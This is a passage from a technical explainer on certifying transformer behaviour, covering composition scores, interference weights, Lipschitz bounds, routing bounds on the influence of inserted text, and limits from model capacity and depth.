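The first term doesn't involve the earlier head. The second is the earlier head's influence through the keys, and it is zero if $W_{QK}W_{OV} = 0$, where $W_{OV}$ is the earlier head's OV map. The third is its influence through the queries, and it is zero if $W_{QK}^{\top}W_{OV} = 0$. Either condition also makes the fourth term zero. If both products are zero, the earlier head has no direct effect on where the later one attends, apart from the scale factor.

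Many newer models use rotary position encoding, which rotates the queries and keys by an amount that depends on their positions, so no single matrix $W_{QK}$ covers all pairs of positions. Testing the key matrix and the query matrix separately solves this. If the key matrix times $W_{OV}$ is zero, it stays zero after rotation. Bounds on size also still hold if they treat the query and key matrices as separate factors, because rotation does not change lengths, as *Controlling changes to attention logits* (2025) notes in a similar calculation.

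Suppose the query channel is closed but the key channel is only small. In the earlier head, the OV map acts on an average of normalized vectors, which has length at most $\sqrt d$, where $d$ is the width of the stream. The later head's normalization then divides by the root mean square of the stream's entries. If that is never below some number $s$, and one holds the scale factor fixed, removing the earlier head's write changes each score by at most

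$$\delta = \frac{d\,\|W_{QK}W_{OV}\|}{s\,\sqrt{d_\text{head}}}.$$

The next step is to convert a change in scores into a change in attention. If each score moves by some $\varepsilon_j$ between $-\delta$ and $\delta$, softmax turns the old attention weight $A_j$ into

$$A'_j = \frac{A_j\,e^{\varepsilon_j}}{\sum_k A_k\,e^{\varepsilon_k}}.$$

The factor $e^{\varepsilon_j}$ lies between $e^{-\delta}$ and $e^{\delta}$. The denominator is an average of such factors, so it lies in the same range. Each attention weight therefore changes by a factor of at most $e^{2\delta}$, up or down. Wu and Xu (2026), in *Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning*, prove the same bound for a model's output probabilities, and their argument applies here because softmax produces both. They also prove that the total probability that moves between options is at most $\tanh(\delta/2)$. If no score changes by more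 than 0.1, no attention weight changes by more than 22%, and at most 5% of the attention moves.

This second bound limits the change in the head's output, because moving a small share of the attention can change the average over positions only slightly. *The Strong Lottery Ticket Hypothesis for Multi-Head Attention Mechanisms* (2025) bounds the change in a head's output using the looser $e^{2\delta} - 1$.

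In GPT-2 Small, $d/\sqrt{d_\text{head}}$ is 96. With $s = 1$ and $\|W_{QK}W_{OV}\| = 0.001$, $\delta$ is about 0.1 and the bound is informative. If the norm is 0.05, $\delta$ is 4.8 and the bound allows an attention weight to change by a factor of about 15,000.

Finding a value for $s$ is harder. GPT-2's normalization adds 0.00001 under the square root to avoid dividing by zero, which guarantees only that the divisor is at least about 0.003. Using that value for $s$ raises $\delta$ from 0.1 to about 30, which is too large for the bound to rule anything out. A useful certificate needs a separate proof that the stream never gets that small. Measuring typical stream vectors would give a larger $s$ but would not prove that it holds for other prompts.

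### Why a low alignment score is not a certificate

Researchers who want to know which components work together usually compute a score instead of a bound. Elhage and colleagues introduced the composition score for pairs of heads, and Wang extends it to any writer and reader under the name coupling coefficient:

$$C = \frac{\|RW\|_F}{\|R\|_F\,\|W\|_F}.$$

The subscript $F$ marks the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The score runs from 0 to 1 and is 0 exactly when $RW = 0$. For other values, Wang derives the formula

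$$C^2 = \sum_{k,\ell} p_k\,q_\ell\,\cos^2\theta_{k\ell}.$$

Here $p_k$ is the share of the reader's total squared gain from its $k$-th input direction, $q_\ell$ is the corresponding share for the writer's $\ell$-th output direction, and $\theta_{k\ell}$ is the angle between those two directions. The $p_k$ sum to 1, and so do the $q_\ell$, so $C^2$ is a weighted average of squared cosines.

The formula also gives the score expected by chance. The squared cosine between a fixed direction and a random one averages $1/d$ in $d$ dimensions. A weighted average of these squared cosines has the same expected value, so $E[C^2] = 1/d$ whatever the gains are. With 768 dimensions, this corresponds to a $C$ of about 0.036.

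An average can be low even if one of its terms is as large as possible. For example, a writer head and a reader head might each have 64 equal gains in a 768-dimensional stream, with one of the writer's directions coinciding with one of the reader's and all other pairs of directions perpendicular. Of the $64 \times 64$ squared cosines, one is 1 and the rest are 0, so $C^2 = 1/4096$ and $C = 1/64$, or about 0.016, which is less than half the chance level. But the signal passes at full strength along the shared direction, and $\|RW\|$ equals $\|R\|\,\|W\|$, the largest value possible under any alignment.

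A connection that is open in every direction can still score only at chance level. If $R$ and $W$ are both the identity matrix, everything the writer produces reaches the reader unchanged, but $C^2$ is exactly $1/d$. Wang chose this normalization so that the map would find selective alignment. That is reasonable for finding circuits, but it makes the score unsuitable for ruling them out.

Undoing the normalization still gives a sound bound from $C$. The operator norm never exceeds the Frobenius norm, so $\|RW\| \le C\,\|R\|_F\,\|W\|_F$. For two heads with 64 equal gains, the right-hand side is $64\,C\,\|R\|\,\|W\|$, so $C$ must be below 1/64 to rule out a fully open channel. This problem disappears when each side has only one direction, as with two individual neurons. $C$ is then the absolute value of the cosine between their weight vectors, and a low value proves that little can pass directly,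 relative to the vectors' lengths.

Attention heads in trained models seem to communicate through very few directions. *Talking Heads* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2024) studied the "Mary and John" task in GPT-2 Small. Earlier work had found "inhibition heads" that make a later "mover head" attend less to the repeated name. These heads demonstrably interact, but their composition scores were not reliably higher than those of random heads.

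Merullo and colleagues could see the connection once they split each inhibition head into its 64 singular channels and scored the channels separately. In head 6 of layer 8, one channel scored five standard deviations above the average. Setting the top channel of a single inhibition head to zero typically reduced the mover head's preference for the correct name by 7–14%. The same approach worked for a connection through values, where two channels stood out, but failed for the connection they tried through keys.

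Yamagiwa and colleagues proposed a different score, the projection kernel, which ignores the gains and sums the squared cosines of the principal angles, giving a value from 0 to 64 for two 64-dimensional subspaces. They argue that the composition score puts too much weight on a few directions with large gains. Over all pairs of heads in GPT-2 Small, the two scores mostly agree, with rank correlations of 0.84 to 0.89. Among pairs in the top 3% on either score, the correlations fall to between −0.25 and 0.19, so the strongest connections under one score are quite different from those under the other.

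To compare the projection kernel with the composition score, Yamagiwa and colleagues checked whether the pairs each ranked highly contained the 36 heads that researchers had linked to the "Mary and John" task. On a measure where 1 is perfect, the projection kernel averaged 0.395 and the composition score 0.265. The projection kernel also did better in two other small models, BLOOM-560M and Qwen2-0.5B.

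A small projection kernel value does not prove that one head cannot pass information to another either. The two heads that share one direction have a kernel value of 1, below the average of $64^2/768 \approx 5.3$ for random subspaces. Yamagiwa and colleagues also report small kernel values for some connections known from the "Mary and John" task, including those from heads that detect repeated names to the keys of an inhibition head.

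### A map of a whole transformer

Wang computed the coupling coefficient for every eligible pair of writer and reader in seven models, from GPT-2 Small to Pythia-6.9B. The writers and readers were attention heads, individual neurons, and the embedding and unembedding matrices. On one consumer graphics card, this took 15 seconds for GPT-2 Small, which has about 630 million such pairs, and 11 minutes for Pythia-6.9B, which has about 130 billion. Compute is therefore not an obstacle to analyses of this kind.

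For each pair of heads, Wang compared $C^2$ with the value expected if one head's directions were rotated at random and the gains were unchanged. The table gives the share of pairs with $C^2$ at least two standard deviations above that value, then the share at least two below.

| Model | Keys | Queries | Values |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 55% / 34% | 61% / 27% | 25% / 65% |
| GPT-2 Large | 63% / 23% | 70% / 15% | 32% / 51% |
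| Pythia-160M | 50% / 27% | 65% / 16% | 21% / 63% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 84% / 4% | 50% / 10% | 31% / 50% |

Averaged over the three channels, 70–89% of the head pairs in each trained model were coupled much more or much less strongly than expected by chance. In untrained models, only 2–3% were far above chance and 2–3% far below it. When two Pythia models were trained, strong couplings appeared within the first thousand steps, and most of the weak ones appeared later. Something in training evidently causes many heads to write where other heads don't read.

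The pairs that score far below chance, which Wang calls "avoidant", are not close to disconnected. For one pair of heads in GPT-2 Small, perfect separation would have been 36 standard deviations below chance, while the typical avoidant pair in that model was 7 to 10 below. A more extreme score would not prove disconnection either, because by Wang's formula the two heads with one fully open channel would score about 40 standard deviations below chance.

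The map is more convincing as a way of finding connections. Induction heads copy what followed an earlier occurrence of the current token, as in the "Aunt Sally" example. They depend on an earlier head that records, at each position, which token came before. Researchers had already identified that head in GPT-2 Small as head 11 of layer 4. Wang's calculation used no information about what any head does, but of all the earlier heads, this one had the strongest key coupling to each of the five induction heads.

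Wang then grouped the heads of GPT-2 Small by their couplings. One group of 30 contained all five induction heads. Wang gave the model random tokens followed by an exact copy and measured how much better it predicted the copy. Replacing the outputs of all 30 heads with their averages removed 94.7% of this advantage. Doing the same to random sets of 30 heads, spread over the layers in the same way, removed a median of 1.9%.

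Results for other models were less clear. In GPT-Neo-125M, removing random sets of heads matched by layer destroyed 97.1% of the advantage, about as much as removing the selected group, so the test shows nothing there. In Pythia-2.8B, the selected group contained 443 of the model's 1,024 heads. Removing random sets of the same size from outside the group destroyed only 2.9% of the advantage, but removing over 40% of a model's heads is a crude test of whether a map is accurate.

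The experiments also show that one can conclude little from cutting a known connection. In GPT-2 Medium, disabling the five clearest induction heads removed only 4.7% of the copying advantage, while disabling the whole group of 47 removed 93.4%. Even a proof that no information reaches those five heads would not have shown that the model cannot copy.

In another experiment, Wang used the couplings to choose two directions of the residual stream and deleted them at every layer. This removed 82–96% of the copying advantage in six models, while deleting two random directions removed at most 3%. However, deleting the chosen directions also raised the loss on ordinary text by 1.3 nats in GPT-2 Large and by 9.7 in Pythia-2.8B. With an increase of 9.7 nats, the probability of the correct token falls by a factor of about 16,000 on a typical prediction, so the deletion damaged far more than copying.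 For the Pythia models, Wang also used activations from random text to choose the directions, so the method did not rely on the weights alone.

### Large connections that do nothing useful

A strong coupling does not prove communication either. Wang notes that the map shows potential connections, but not which ones carry signals on real inputs. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) at Anthropic studied this difference in a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters and no normalization. They calculated its "virtual weights", the products of matrices that give the direct effect of one unit on another through the residual stream. The units were input tokens, positions, output tokens and 4,096 features that an auxiliary network had learned from the MLP layer, which gave about 331 million virtual weights.

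The model cannot set each connection independently because so many of them share a stream of only 256 dimensions. Some virtual weights are therefore by-products of others, and Turner and colleagues call them interference weights if they are irrelevant or harmful to the model's predictions. For example, the largest direct weight from the token "IN" to any output token promotes "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data.

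Turner and colleagues measured how much each weight changes the model's output on average, which they call its effectiveness. For samples of weights, they also measured whether removing each one makes predictions worse. Helpful and harmful weights occurred at every magnitude. The "utions" weight was about a thousandth as effective as the most effective weights from "IN", because other parts of the model outweighed its effect. Removing the least effective 70% of all virtual weights raised the loss by only about 0.01 nats.

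Sometimes the largest weights were the useful ones. For example, a feature that responds to Chinese text had its largest weights to Chinese punctuation and to pieces of Chinese characters. But an analyst can't determine from magnitude which connections matter.

Interference makes a bound harder to prove, because the bound has to count the "utions" weight at full size, however little it matters on ordinary text. The analyst can't drop the weight because effectiveness is an average over the training data, and a strange prompt might weaken the parts of the model that normally outweigh it. To prove that this model never continues "IN" with "utions", one would have to show that the other contributions always outweigh it.

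Large weights can also cancel each other. One feature in the model activates on line breaks in computer code, yet its largest positive inputs come from the token's position in the text. Position reaches the feature both directly and through attention. Turner and colleagues found that these two contributions almost exactly offset each other, so their sum is roughly constant. Bounding each connection separately and adding the results would therefore greatly overstate how much position can affect the feature.

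## Can bounds on single connections be combined into a bound on the whole model?

Proving that one head cannot pass anything directly to another rules out only that connection. Other components may still read what the first head writes and pass it on to the second, so a claim about the whole model has to cover every indirect path too.

### Counting the routes

Elhage and colleagues count routes by writing an attention-only transformer as a product. If one holds the attention weights and normalization factors fixed, each layer is linear: it passes the stream on unchanged and adds the outputs of its heads. With twelve layers of twelve heads, the network is

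$$(I + H_{12,1} + \dots + H_{12,12}) \cdots (I + H_{1,1} + \dots + H_{1,12}),$$

where $H_{l,h}$ is the linear map of head $h$ in layer $l$, and the identity matrix $I$ stands for skipping the layer. Multiplying this out gives one term for every way of choosing one item from each bracket. Each bracket offers thirteen items, so there are $13^{12}$ terms, or about $2.3 \times 10^{13}$. Each term is a path through the network.

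Suppose someone proves that a head in layer 3 writes nothing that the value matrix of a head in layer 9 can read. There are five layers between them and thirteen possible paths through each, so $13^5 = 371{,}293$ routes lead from the first head to the second. The proof rules out only the direct route, so the first head could still affect the second through the other 371,292.

One could try to rule out all of these routes by tracking which directions the first head's output can reach. If a later head reads any of these directions, every direction it can write may become reachable too. In GPT-2 Small, the twelve heads of one layer can together write into all 768 dimensions of the residual stream, so unless many matrix products are exactly zero, the reachable set could grow to the whole stream within a layer or two. MLP layers make this worse because they add more routes. They are also non-linear,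 so their response to a sum of signals is not the sum of their responses to each one, and the network no longer splits into separate paths.

### Multiplying the gains

If the routes cannot be closed, one can still try to limit how much gets through them. The usual tool is the Lipschitz constant, the largest ratio of output change to input change. Suppose layer $i$ turns the stream $x$ into $x + f_i(x)$, and $f_i$ has Lipschitz constant $g_i$. For any two streams $x$ and $y$,

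$$\|(x + f_i(x)) - (y + f_i(y))\| \le \|x-y\| + \|f_i(x) - f_i(y)\| \le (1+g_i)\,\|x-y\|.$$

Each layer therefore enlarges a difference by a factor of at most $1+g_i$. The next layer starts from the enlarged difference, so the factors multiply, as *Regularisation of Neural Networks by Enforcing Lipschitz Continuity* (2018) explains for residual networks in general:

$$L \le \prod_i (1+g_i).$$

For two layers, the product is $(1 + g_1)(1 + g_2) = 1 + g_1 + g_2 + g_1g_2$, with one term for each way of using or skipping the layers. The bound therefore covers every path through the layers, and it also accounts for MLP layers.

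It also turns a bound on one component into a bound on the model. Suppose a head's write never exceeds length $w$. If one deletes the head, the stream just after it changes by at most $w$, and the final stream by at most $w$ times the product of $(1+g_j)$ over the later layers. (One can measure changes over all positions together or at the most affected position, as long as $w$ and every $g_j$ use the same measure.)

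With twelve layers and $g = 0.5$ in each, the product is $1.5^{12} \approx 130$. A head in layer 3 with $w = 0.01$ has nine layers after it, and $1.5^9 \approx 38$, so it can change the final stream by at most 0.38.

The change grows by a factor of 130 only if every layer responds with the largest possible gain and in exactly the direction of the incoming change. In a space of hundreds of dimensions, two unrelated directions are nearly perpendicular. If each layer's response is half as long as the incoming change but perpendicular to it, the change grows by a factor of $\sqrt{1+0.25} \approx 1.12$ per layer and only 3.8 over twelve layers. Most directions also have a smaller gain than the maximum. With a gain of 0.1 and perpendicular responses, the change grows by 6% over the twelve layers.

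Typical errors hardly grow, but worst-case errors compound, as Gross and colleagues also found in their proofs about small transformers. A proof can't assume that errors stay typical, because an attacker may look for an input on which they reinforce each other. The 2019 paper *Preventing Gradient Attenuation in Lipschitz Constrained Convolutional Networks* says that the bound $1+g$ for a residual layer may be loose, but that a tighter one is not easy to determine.

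### Attention, normalization and softmax

A value like 0.5 is very optimistic for an attention layer. Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2020) proved in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* that ordinary dot-product attention has no finite Lipschitz constant if its inputs can be arbitrarily large.

There is no limit on how much an attention head can amplify a change in its input, because the input determines both what the head copies and where it attends. Suppose three positions hold the numbers 100, −100 and 0, the score between two positions is the product of their numbers, and the head copies the numbers themselves. At the third position all the scores are 0, so the head averages the three numbers and outputs 0. If the third number changes to 0.1, the scores become 10, −10 and 0.01. Nearly all the attention then goes to the first position, and the output rises to almost 100, about 1,000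 times the change in the input. If the first two numbers were 1,000 and −1,000, a change of only 0.01 would raise the output to almost 1,000, a ratio of about 100,000.

Normalization rules out arbitrarily large inputs, which makes the constant finite. Yudin, Kudriashov and colleagues (2025), in *Pay Attention to Attention Distribution*, prove that for one head it is at most

$$\|W_V\|\,\sqrt{n}\,\left(1 + 2R^2\|A\|\right),$$

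where $n$ is the number of tokens, $R$ the maximum length of each input vector, and $A$ the QK map divided by $\sqrt{d_\text{head}}$. (They leave out the output matrix.) In GPT-2 Small, $R^2$ is about 768. If $\|W_V\| = 1$ and $\|A\| = 0.1$, the bound for a prompt of 100 tokens is about 1,550. Twelve layers with that gain would give a product of about $10^{38}$.

The dependence on length partly reflects how real models behave. *How Smooth Is Attention?* (2023) measured sensitivity in BERT and GPT-2 and found that on real text it grew roughly like $n^{1/4}$, where $n$ is the number of tokens. With vectors specially constructed and fed to the attention layer, it grew like $\sqrt n$. Going from 100 to 10,000 tokens would multiply sensitivity by about 3 on ordinary text and by 10 in the worst case. It's unclear whether any text would produce the constructed vectors.

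Yudin and colleagues also give a tighter bound that depends on how the head spreads its attention. When nearly all the attention is on one token, small changes in the scores have little effect, so the bound is smaller. But finding out where the attention goes requires running the model on an input.

Normalization has its own gain, which is large when the stream is small. If the root mean square of the stream's entries is 0.01, a change perpendicular to the stream comes out 100 times larger. In GPT-2, the small constant under the square root limits this factor to about 316. Using this limit in the twelve-layer example turns each 0.5 into 158, and the product rises from 130 to about $10^{26}$. Avoiding this requires a separate proof that the stream never gets small, as with the bound for a pair of heads.

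Nair (2025), in *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz*, proved that softmax's output changes by at most half as much as the scores, whichever standard measure of length ($\ell_p$ norm) is used. The large swings in the example therefore came from the scores, which multiply one position's content by another's.

A small change in logits can still change which token is chosen. Suppose two tokens have logits of 10.00 and 10.01. Raising the first by 0.02 changes each token's probability by at most half a percentage point, but a rule that always picks the most likely token now picks the first instead of the second. That token becomes part of the next input, so the rest of the text may differ completely.

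A certificate therefore needs a margin as well as a Lipschitz constant. If the top logit leads by $m$ and the logits as a whole have Lipschitz constant $L$, no change to the input shorter than

$$\frac{m}{\sqrt2\,L}$$

can alter the choice, as Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, explain. (The $\sqrt2$ appears because two logits can move in opposite directions.) With $m = 5$ and $L = 130$, this radius is 0.027. Swapping one token for another usually changes the input by much more than that, so the certificate covers slightly perturbed embeddings of one prompt but probably no other prompts.

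### Tighter estimates

The method and the networks may each contribute to this looseness. For a plain feedforward network, where each layer replaces the vector instead of adding to it, the product bound is the product of the weight matrices' operator norms. *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias* (Kuang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example where this bound is very loose. Let $y = \max(0, 1000x)$ and $z = \max(0, -1000y)$. The product bound is a million, but $y$ is never negative, so $z$ is always 0 and the true Lipschitz constant is 0.

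Semidefinite methods get tighter bounds by using more information about the non-linear step. When the input to $\max(0,\cdot)$ changes, its output changes by between 0 and 1 times as much. For example, bounding the two terms of $\max(0,3x) - \max(0,2x)$ separately gives $3 + 2 = 5$. Using the fact that neither term's slope can be negative lowers the bound to 3, because the terms partly offset each other. The true constant is 1, because the expression equals $x$ for positive $x$ and 0 otherwise.

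LipSDP, which Fazlyab and colleagues introduced in 2019, writes this property as a quadratic inequality for each neuron. It then searches for non-negative multipliers that combine the inequalities into a bound on the whole network. Any multipliers that satisfy the resulting matrix condition prove the bound. As *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* (2026) notes, the matrix grows with the network's depth, so the search takes a lot of computation for deep networks. Newer methods split the problem layer by layer.

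The gain from these methods can be modest. For a three-layer network that classifies handwritten digits, Kuang and colleagues got 26.78 from the product bound and 17.88 from ECLipsE, one of the layer-by-layer methods, in just under five minutes. They also tried a simpler method, which rescales the weights around each neuron. For example, doubling a neuron's incoming weights and bias and halving its outgoing weights changes the matrix norms but not the network's function. Searching for the best such rescaling lowered the product bound to 21.94 in 31 seconds, more than half of ECLipsE's improvement.

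Semidefinite methods also do not use the biases, which determine where each neuron switches on. Kuang and colleagues show that leaving them out can make the bound arbitrarily loose, because the steep parts of different neurons may cancel or never occur at the same input.

Restricting the inputs to a small region can help far more. Xu and Sivaranjani (2025), in *ECLipsE-Gen-Local*, tested a 30-layer feedforward network whose product bound was about $3 \times 10^{10}$. At their test point, the actual rate of change was 0.0015. As they shrank the region around that point, their proven bound fell close to this value. The network may be steeper elsewhere, so the gap between the product bound and the rate at that point isn't necessarily all looseness. Still, a global bound may be almost uninformative about a particular input. Their method covers feedforward networks, and they leave residual networks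 for future work.

### Training for a small constant

A developer can train a model to have a small Lipschitz constant, but the residual connection makes this harder, because adding the output of even a layer with gain 1 to the stream can double a change. One solution is to subtract the output of a suitable layer instead. *Approximation theory for 1-Lipschitz ResNets* (2025) studies layers of the form $x - \tau W^{\top}\sigma(Wx+b)$, where $\sigma$ never decreases. When $x$ changes, the subtracted term never changes in the opposite direction, so with a small enough step $\tau$ the layer cannot enlarge the difference between any two inputs.

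This approach now works for large image classifiers. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, trained models with 1 to 2 billion parameters and a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. They kept the main weight matrices orthogonal, so every gain is exactly 1, and mixed information between image positions by shifting entries sideways. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, this raised the share of images that were classified correctly and had a proof of stability by up to 8 percentage points over earlier Lipschitz models. They left out attention because they found no simple way to control its Lipschitz constant.

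Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025), in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, kept attention but removed layer normalization, divided attention scores by the head's dimension instead of its square root, and replaced $x + f(x)$ with a weighted average of $x$ and $f(x)$. They also capped the norm of every weight matrix throughout training. A transformer with 2 million parameters, trained on Shakespeare, had a proven Lipschitz constant below 2 and predicted the next token with 60% accuracy.

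The results for a model with 145 million parameters, trained on internet text, were much worse:

| Model | Proven Lipschitz bound | Next-token accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Strict caps on the weights | 10 | 21.2% |
| Looser caps | $10^{110}$ | 36.5% |
| Loosest caps, more training data | $10^{264}$ | 39.5% |
| Ordinary baseline | none | 39.4% |

A bound of $10^{264}$ is useless as a certificate because no two different prompts are close enough for it to apply. The true constant is probably far smaller. On a batch of 393,000 tokens, the largest activation in that model was 160, compared with 148,480 in the baseline. Newhouse and colleagues conclude that the model operates far from its worst case. They combined the layers' bounds in a simple way, so a better calculation would presumably lower the overall bound, but nobody knows whether it would lower it enough to make a usable certificate.

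Kuang and colleagues are more optimistic about product bounds. They replaced the usual non-linear step with paired sines and cosines, and trained small networks directly against the product bound. For most of the limits they tried, these networks fitted the data better than ones built with semidefinite methods. This suggests the product bound is reasonable to use when a network can be trained to suit it, but the finding doesn't help someone who has to certify an existing model. As of October 2026, Brau and colleagues knew of no transformer with certified radii comparable to those of convolutional image models.

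### Influence in one recorded run

Much of the looseness comes from allowing for every possible attention pattern. In *Sightline*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) instead bound influence within a single run, using the attention weights from that run. They study software that inserts texts into a prompt, such as a user's question or a retrieved document, and must determine which of these texts the model's output depends on.

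Their calculation starts with one head. Let $\hat h_s$ be the normalized stream at an earlier position $s$, and $o_t$ what the head writes at position $t$. The effect of a very small change in $\hat h_s$ is

$$\frac{\partial o_t}{\partial \hat h_s} = (C + M_{ts})\,a_{ts}, \qquad C = W_OW_V, \qquad M_{ts} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d_\text{head}}}\,W_O(v_s-\bar o_t)\,(W_K^{\top}q_t)^{\top}.$$

Here $a_{ts}$ is the attention weight of $t$ on $s$, $v_s$ is the value vector at $s$, $\bar o_t$ is the attention-weighted average of the value vectors, and $q_t$ is the query at $t$. The matrix $C$ is the head's OV map and gives the change in what the head copies from $s$. The matrix $M_{ts}$ gives the effect of the change in where the head attends. The attention weight multiplies both, so the size of the effect is at most $a_{ts}c_{ts}$, where $c_{ts}$ combines the norms of the other factors.

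Xu and colleagues then follow this influence through the layers. They give the inserted text's positions a value of 1 and all others 0. At each layer, the new value at position $t$ is

$$\theta_t^{l+1} = \Lambda_t^l\,\theta_t^l + \rho_t^l \sum_{s<t}\sum_h a_{ts}^{lh}\,c_{ts}^{lh}\,\theta_s^l.$$

The first part is influence that was already at $t$, multiplied by a bound $\Lambda$ on how much the layer can amplify it. The second is influence arriving from earlier positions through each head $h$, multiplied by a bound $\rho$ on how much the residual connection and MLP can then amplify it. The constants $c$ now also include the gain of normalization. By the routing theorem, $\theta_t^l$ is an upper bound on the first-order effect of the inserted text at position $t$, meaning the effect there of a very small change to the text's embeddings. If no chain of attention leads from the text to $t$,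 this effect is exactly zero.

An exact zero is rare in practice, because softmax gives a positive weight to every token that isn't masked. A route is absent only where the architecture blocks it, for example where a layer can attend to only a limited number of earlier tokens. Everywhere else, the theorem gives a positive upper bound, which may be small.

Xu and colleagues prove that a text can influence a model's output even when it receives almost no attention. Their example is a head that can attend either to an inserted value $u$ or to a fixed "sink" position. The inserted value's score is $20u$ and the sink's is 0, so the value itself determines how much attention it gets. In the recorded run $u = -1$, and the inserted value gets about two billionths of the attention. If $u$ had been 1, it would have received nearly all of it, and the model would have picked a different token.

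A small gradient doesn't prove a small effect either. Suppose the logit of the chosen token is $20u$ and the only alternative has a logit of 0. At $u = 1$, the model is almost certain of its choice, and the derivative of the log-probability with respect to $u$ is about $4 \times 10^{-8}$. At $u = -1$, the model chooses the other token. This problem matters in practice because confident answers are common. For one in five of its outputs, Qwen3-8B left less than 1% of the probability to other tokens. Strong attention doesn't prove influence, since the head's OV map may be zero or another head may cancel what it writes.

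They checked all thirteen of their formal results in Lean, a programming language in which a computer verifies every step of a proof. This rules out errors in deriving the results from their mathematical model of a transformer.

Real models were less extreme than the counterexamples. In all 11,746 cases where an inserted text affected Qwen3-8B's output, at least eleven heads gave the text 1% or more of their attention. The direct route, from the text to the output positions within a single layer, carried a median of 71% of the effect of removing the text, so indirect routes matter but usually carry less. Because faint attention doesn't prove that a text has no influence, their tool uses a threshold fitted to labeled examples. With the threshold set to miss about 1% of the true influences, the tool correctly dismissed 44–66% of the texts that had none, depending on the model. The 1% miss rate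 is a statistical guarantee and assumes that new cases resemble the labeled ones.

The routing bound depends on data, since $a_{ts}$, $v_s$, $\bar o_t$ and $q_t$ all come from the recorded run. It covers only very small changes around one input, and a different text in the same place would produce different attention weights. A bound from the model's weights alone would have to use the worst-case value of each quantity. In a model of GPT-2 Small's size, with all matrix norms equal to 1 and no biases, an attention weight of 1 and vectors of maximum length give a gain of up to 193 for one head and one pair of positions. Multiplying gains of that size across the layers again produces astronomically large bounds.

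## What do a model's size, depth and wiring rule out?

Some limits on what a model can do follow from its size, its number of layers or the pattern of its connections, and they hold whatever values training gives the weights. By contrast, multiplying worst-case gains across layers requires the actual weights and usually gives bounds too large to use.

### What fits in the weights

Weights that take up $B$ bits have at most $2^B$ possible settings, so they define at most $2^B$ functions. If the decoding procedure is fixed, including the prompts and a rule that always picks the top token, each setting produces one output. Together, the settings can produce at most $2^B$ of the $2^K$ possible strings of $K$ bits, a fraction of at most $2^{B-K}$.

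One billion 16-bit weights take up $B = 16$ billion bits, or 2 gigabytes. Three gigabytes of random data is $K = 24$ billion bits. The chance that any setting of the weights reproduces that data is at most $2^{B-K} = 2^{-8{,}000{,}000{,}000}$, however someone trains the model. If an attacker can also choose a prompt of $P$ bits, the chance rises to at most $2^{B+P-K}$, so reproducing the data would take a prompt of about a gigabyte.

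The argument requires random data, because a short program can print 3 gigabytes of zeros and ordinary text compresses well. Proving that one particular file does not fit would require showing that it has no short description, and no algorithm can compute the length of the shortest description in general. The bound also does not rule out that the model stores two of the three gigabytes perfectly.

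Counting is a poor way to rule out dangerous knowledge, because a page of instructions takes only a few thousand bytes and fits easily into any large language model. Counting is more useful for LoRA adapters, small sets of extra weights that people train on top of a frozen model and often share separately. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (Tan, Du and Feng, 2026) points out that an adapter's capacity limits what it can reveal about its training data. The paper's smallest adapter has about 12,000 parameters, or 24 kilobytes at 16 bits each, so it almost certainly cannot reveal a whole megabyte of random passwords.

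Trained models store much less than the proven limit. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained small GPT-style models on 704-bit sequences of random tokens. Such data has no pattern to learn, so a model can only get better at predicting a sequence by memorizing it. As the dataset grew, the total memorized bits rose and then leveled off. Tan and colleagues used the same method on adapters. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) used random labels instead, and *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an earlier estimate based on invented facts.

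| Setup | Bits per parameter |
|---|---|
| Proven limit for 16-bit weights | 16 |
| Random tokens, 16-bit training (Morris and colleagues) | 3.51 |
| Random tokens, 32-bit training (Morris and colleagues) | 3.83 |
| Random tokens, fine-tuning a whole small model (Tan and colleagues) | 3.95 |
| Random tokens, LoRA adapters on that model (Tan and colleagues) | 2.0–3.4 |
| Invented facts (cited in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*) | about 2 |
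| Random labels (*How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*) | 0.78 |

At 3.5 bits per parameter, the model with a billion weights would hold about 0.44 gigabytes instead of 2. But the measured figures are not upper limits. Morris and colleagues describe theirs as lower bounds on capacity, because training may miss better settings of the weights. A measurement can also depend heavily on a detail of the setup. In one of Tan and colleagues' experiments, an adapter on a frozen model with random weights stored 0.71 bits per parameter, but it stored 3.23 when training could also adjust a single number that scaled all the logits.

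A model's capacity also doesn't reveal what it has stored. Tan and colleagues planted two-digit secrets in the training data for an adapter. The adapter stored 92% of the secret bits when trained to imitate the answers, but none when trained on the same task with reinforcement learning.

### How far information can travel in L layers

Depth limits how many dependent steps a model can carry out in one forward pass (one run through its layers). *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (Ye, Fu and colleagues, 2026) proves an exact limit of this kind for a simplified transformer that must decide, for every pair of nodes in a graph, whether a path connects them. The diameter of a graph is the largest distance between two connected nodes, counted in edges along the shortest path.

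With suitable weights, $L$ layers are enough for every graph of diameter up to $3^L$. But with any choice of non-negative weights, the model gets some graph of diameter $3^L+1$ wrong if it handles graphs of at least $\frac{7}{3}\cdot 3^L + 2$ nodes. For example, a two-layer model with non-negative weights gets some graph of diameter 10 wrong if it handles graphs of at least 23 nodes.

The model has one token per node. Token $i$ starts with a list of numbers that are positive for node $i$ and its neighbors and zero for all other nodes. If $h$ is the matrix whose rows are these lists, each layer computes

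$$S = \max(0,\; hWh^{\top}), \qquad h \;\leftarrow\; \left[\,h,\ \tfrac{1}{n}Sh\,\right],$$

where $n$ is the number of nodes. Each token scores every other token and appends a sum of their lists, weighted by the scores. There is no softmax, causal mask or MLP layer. At the end, the model answers "connected" for $i$ and $j$ if the entries for $j$ in row $i$ have a positive sum.

No number in this calculation is negative, so nothing can cancel. If token $u$ ever gives a positive score to a token $v$ in a separate part of the graph, $u$ copies $v$'s entry for $v$, and the final answer wrongly marks them as "connected". The proof has two cases, depending on whether this ever happens.

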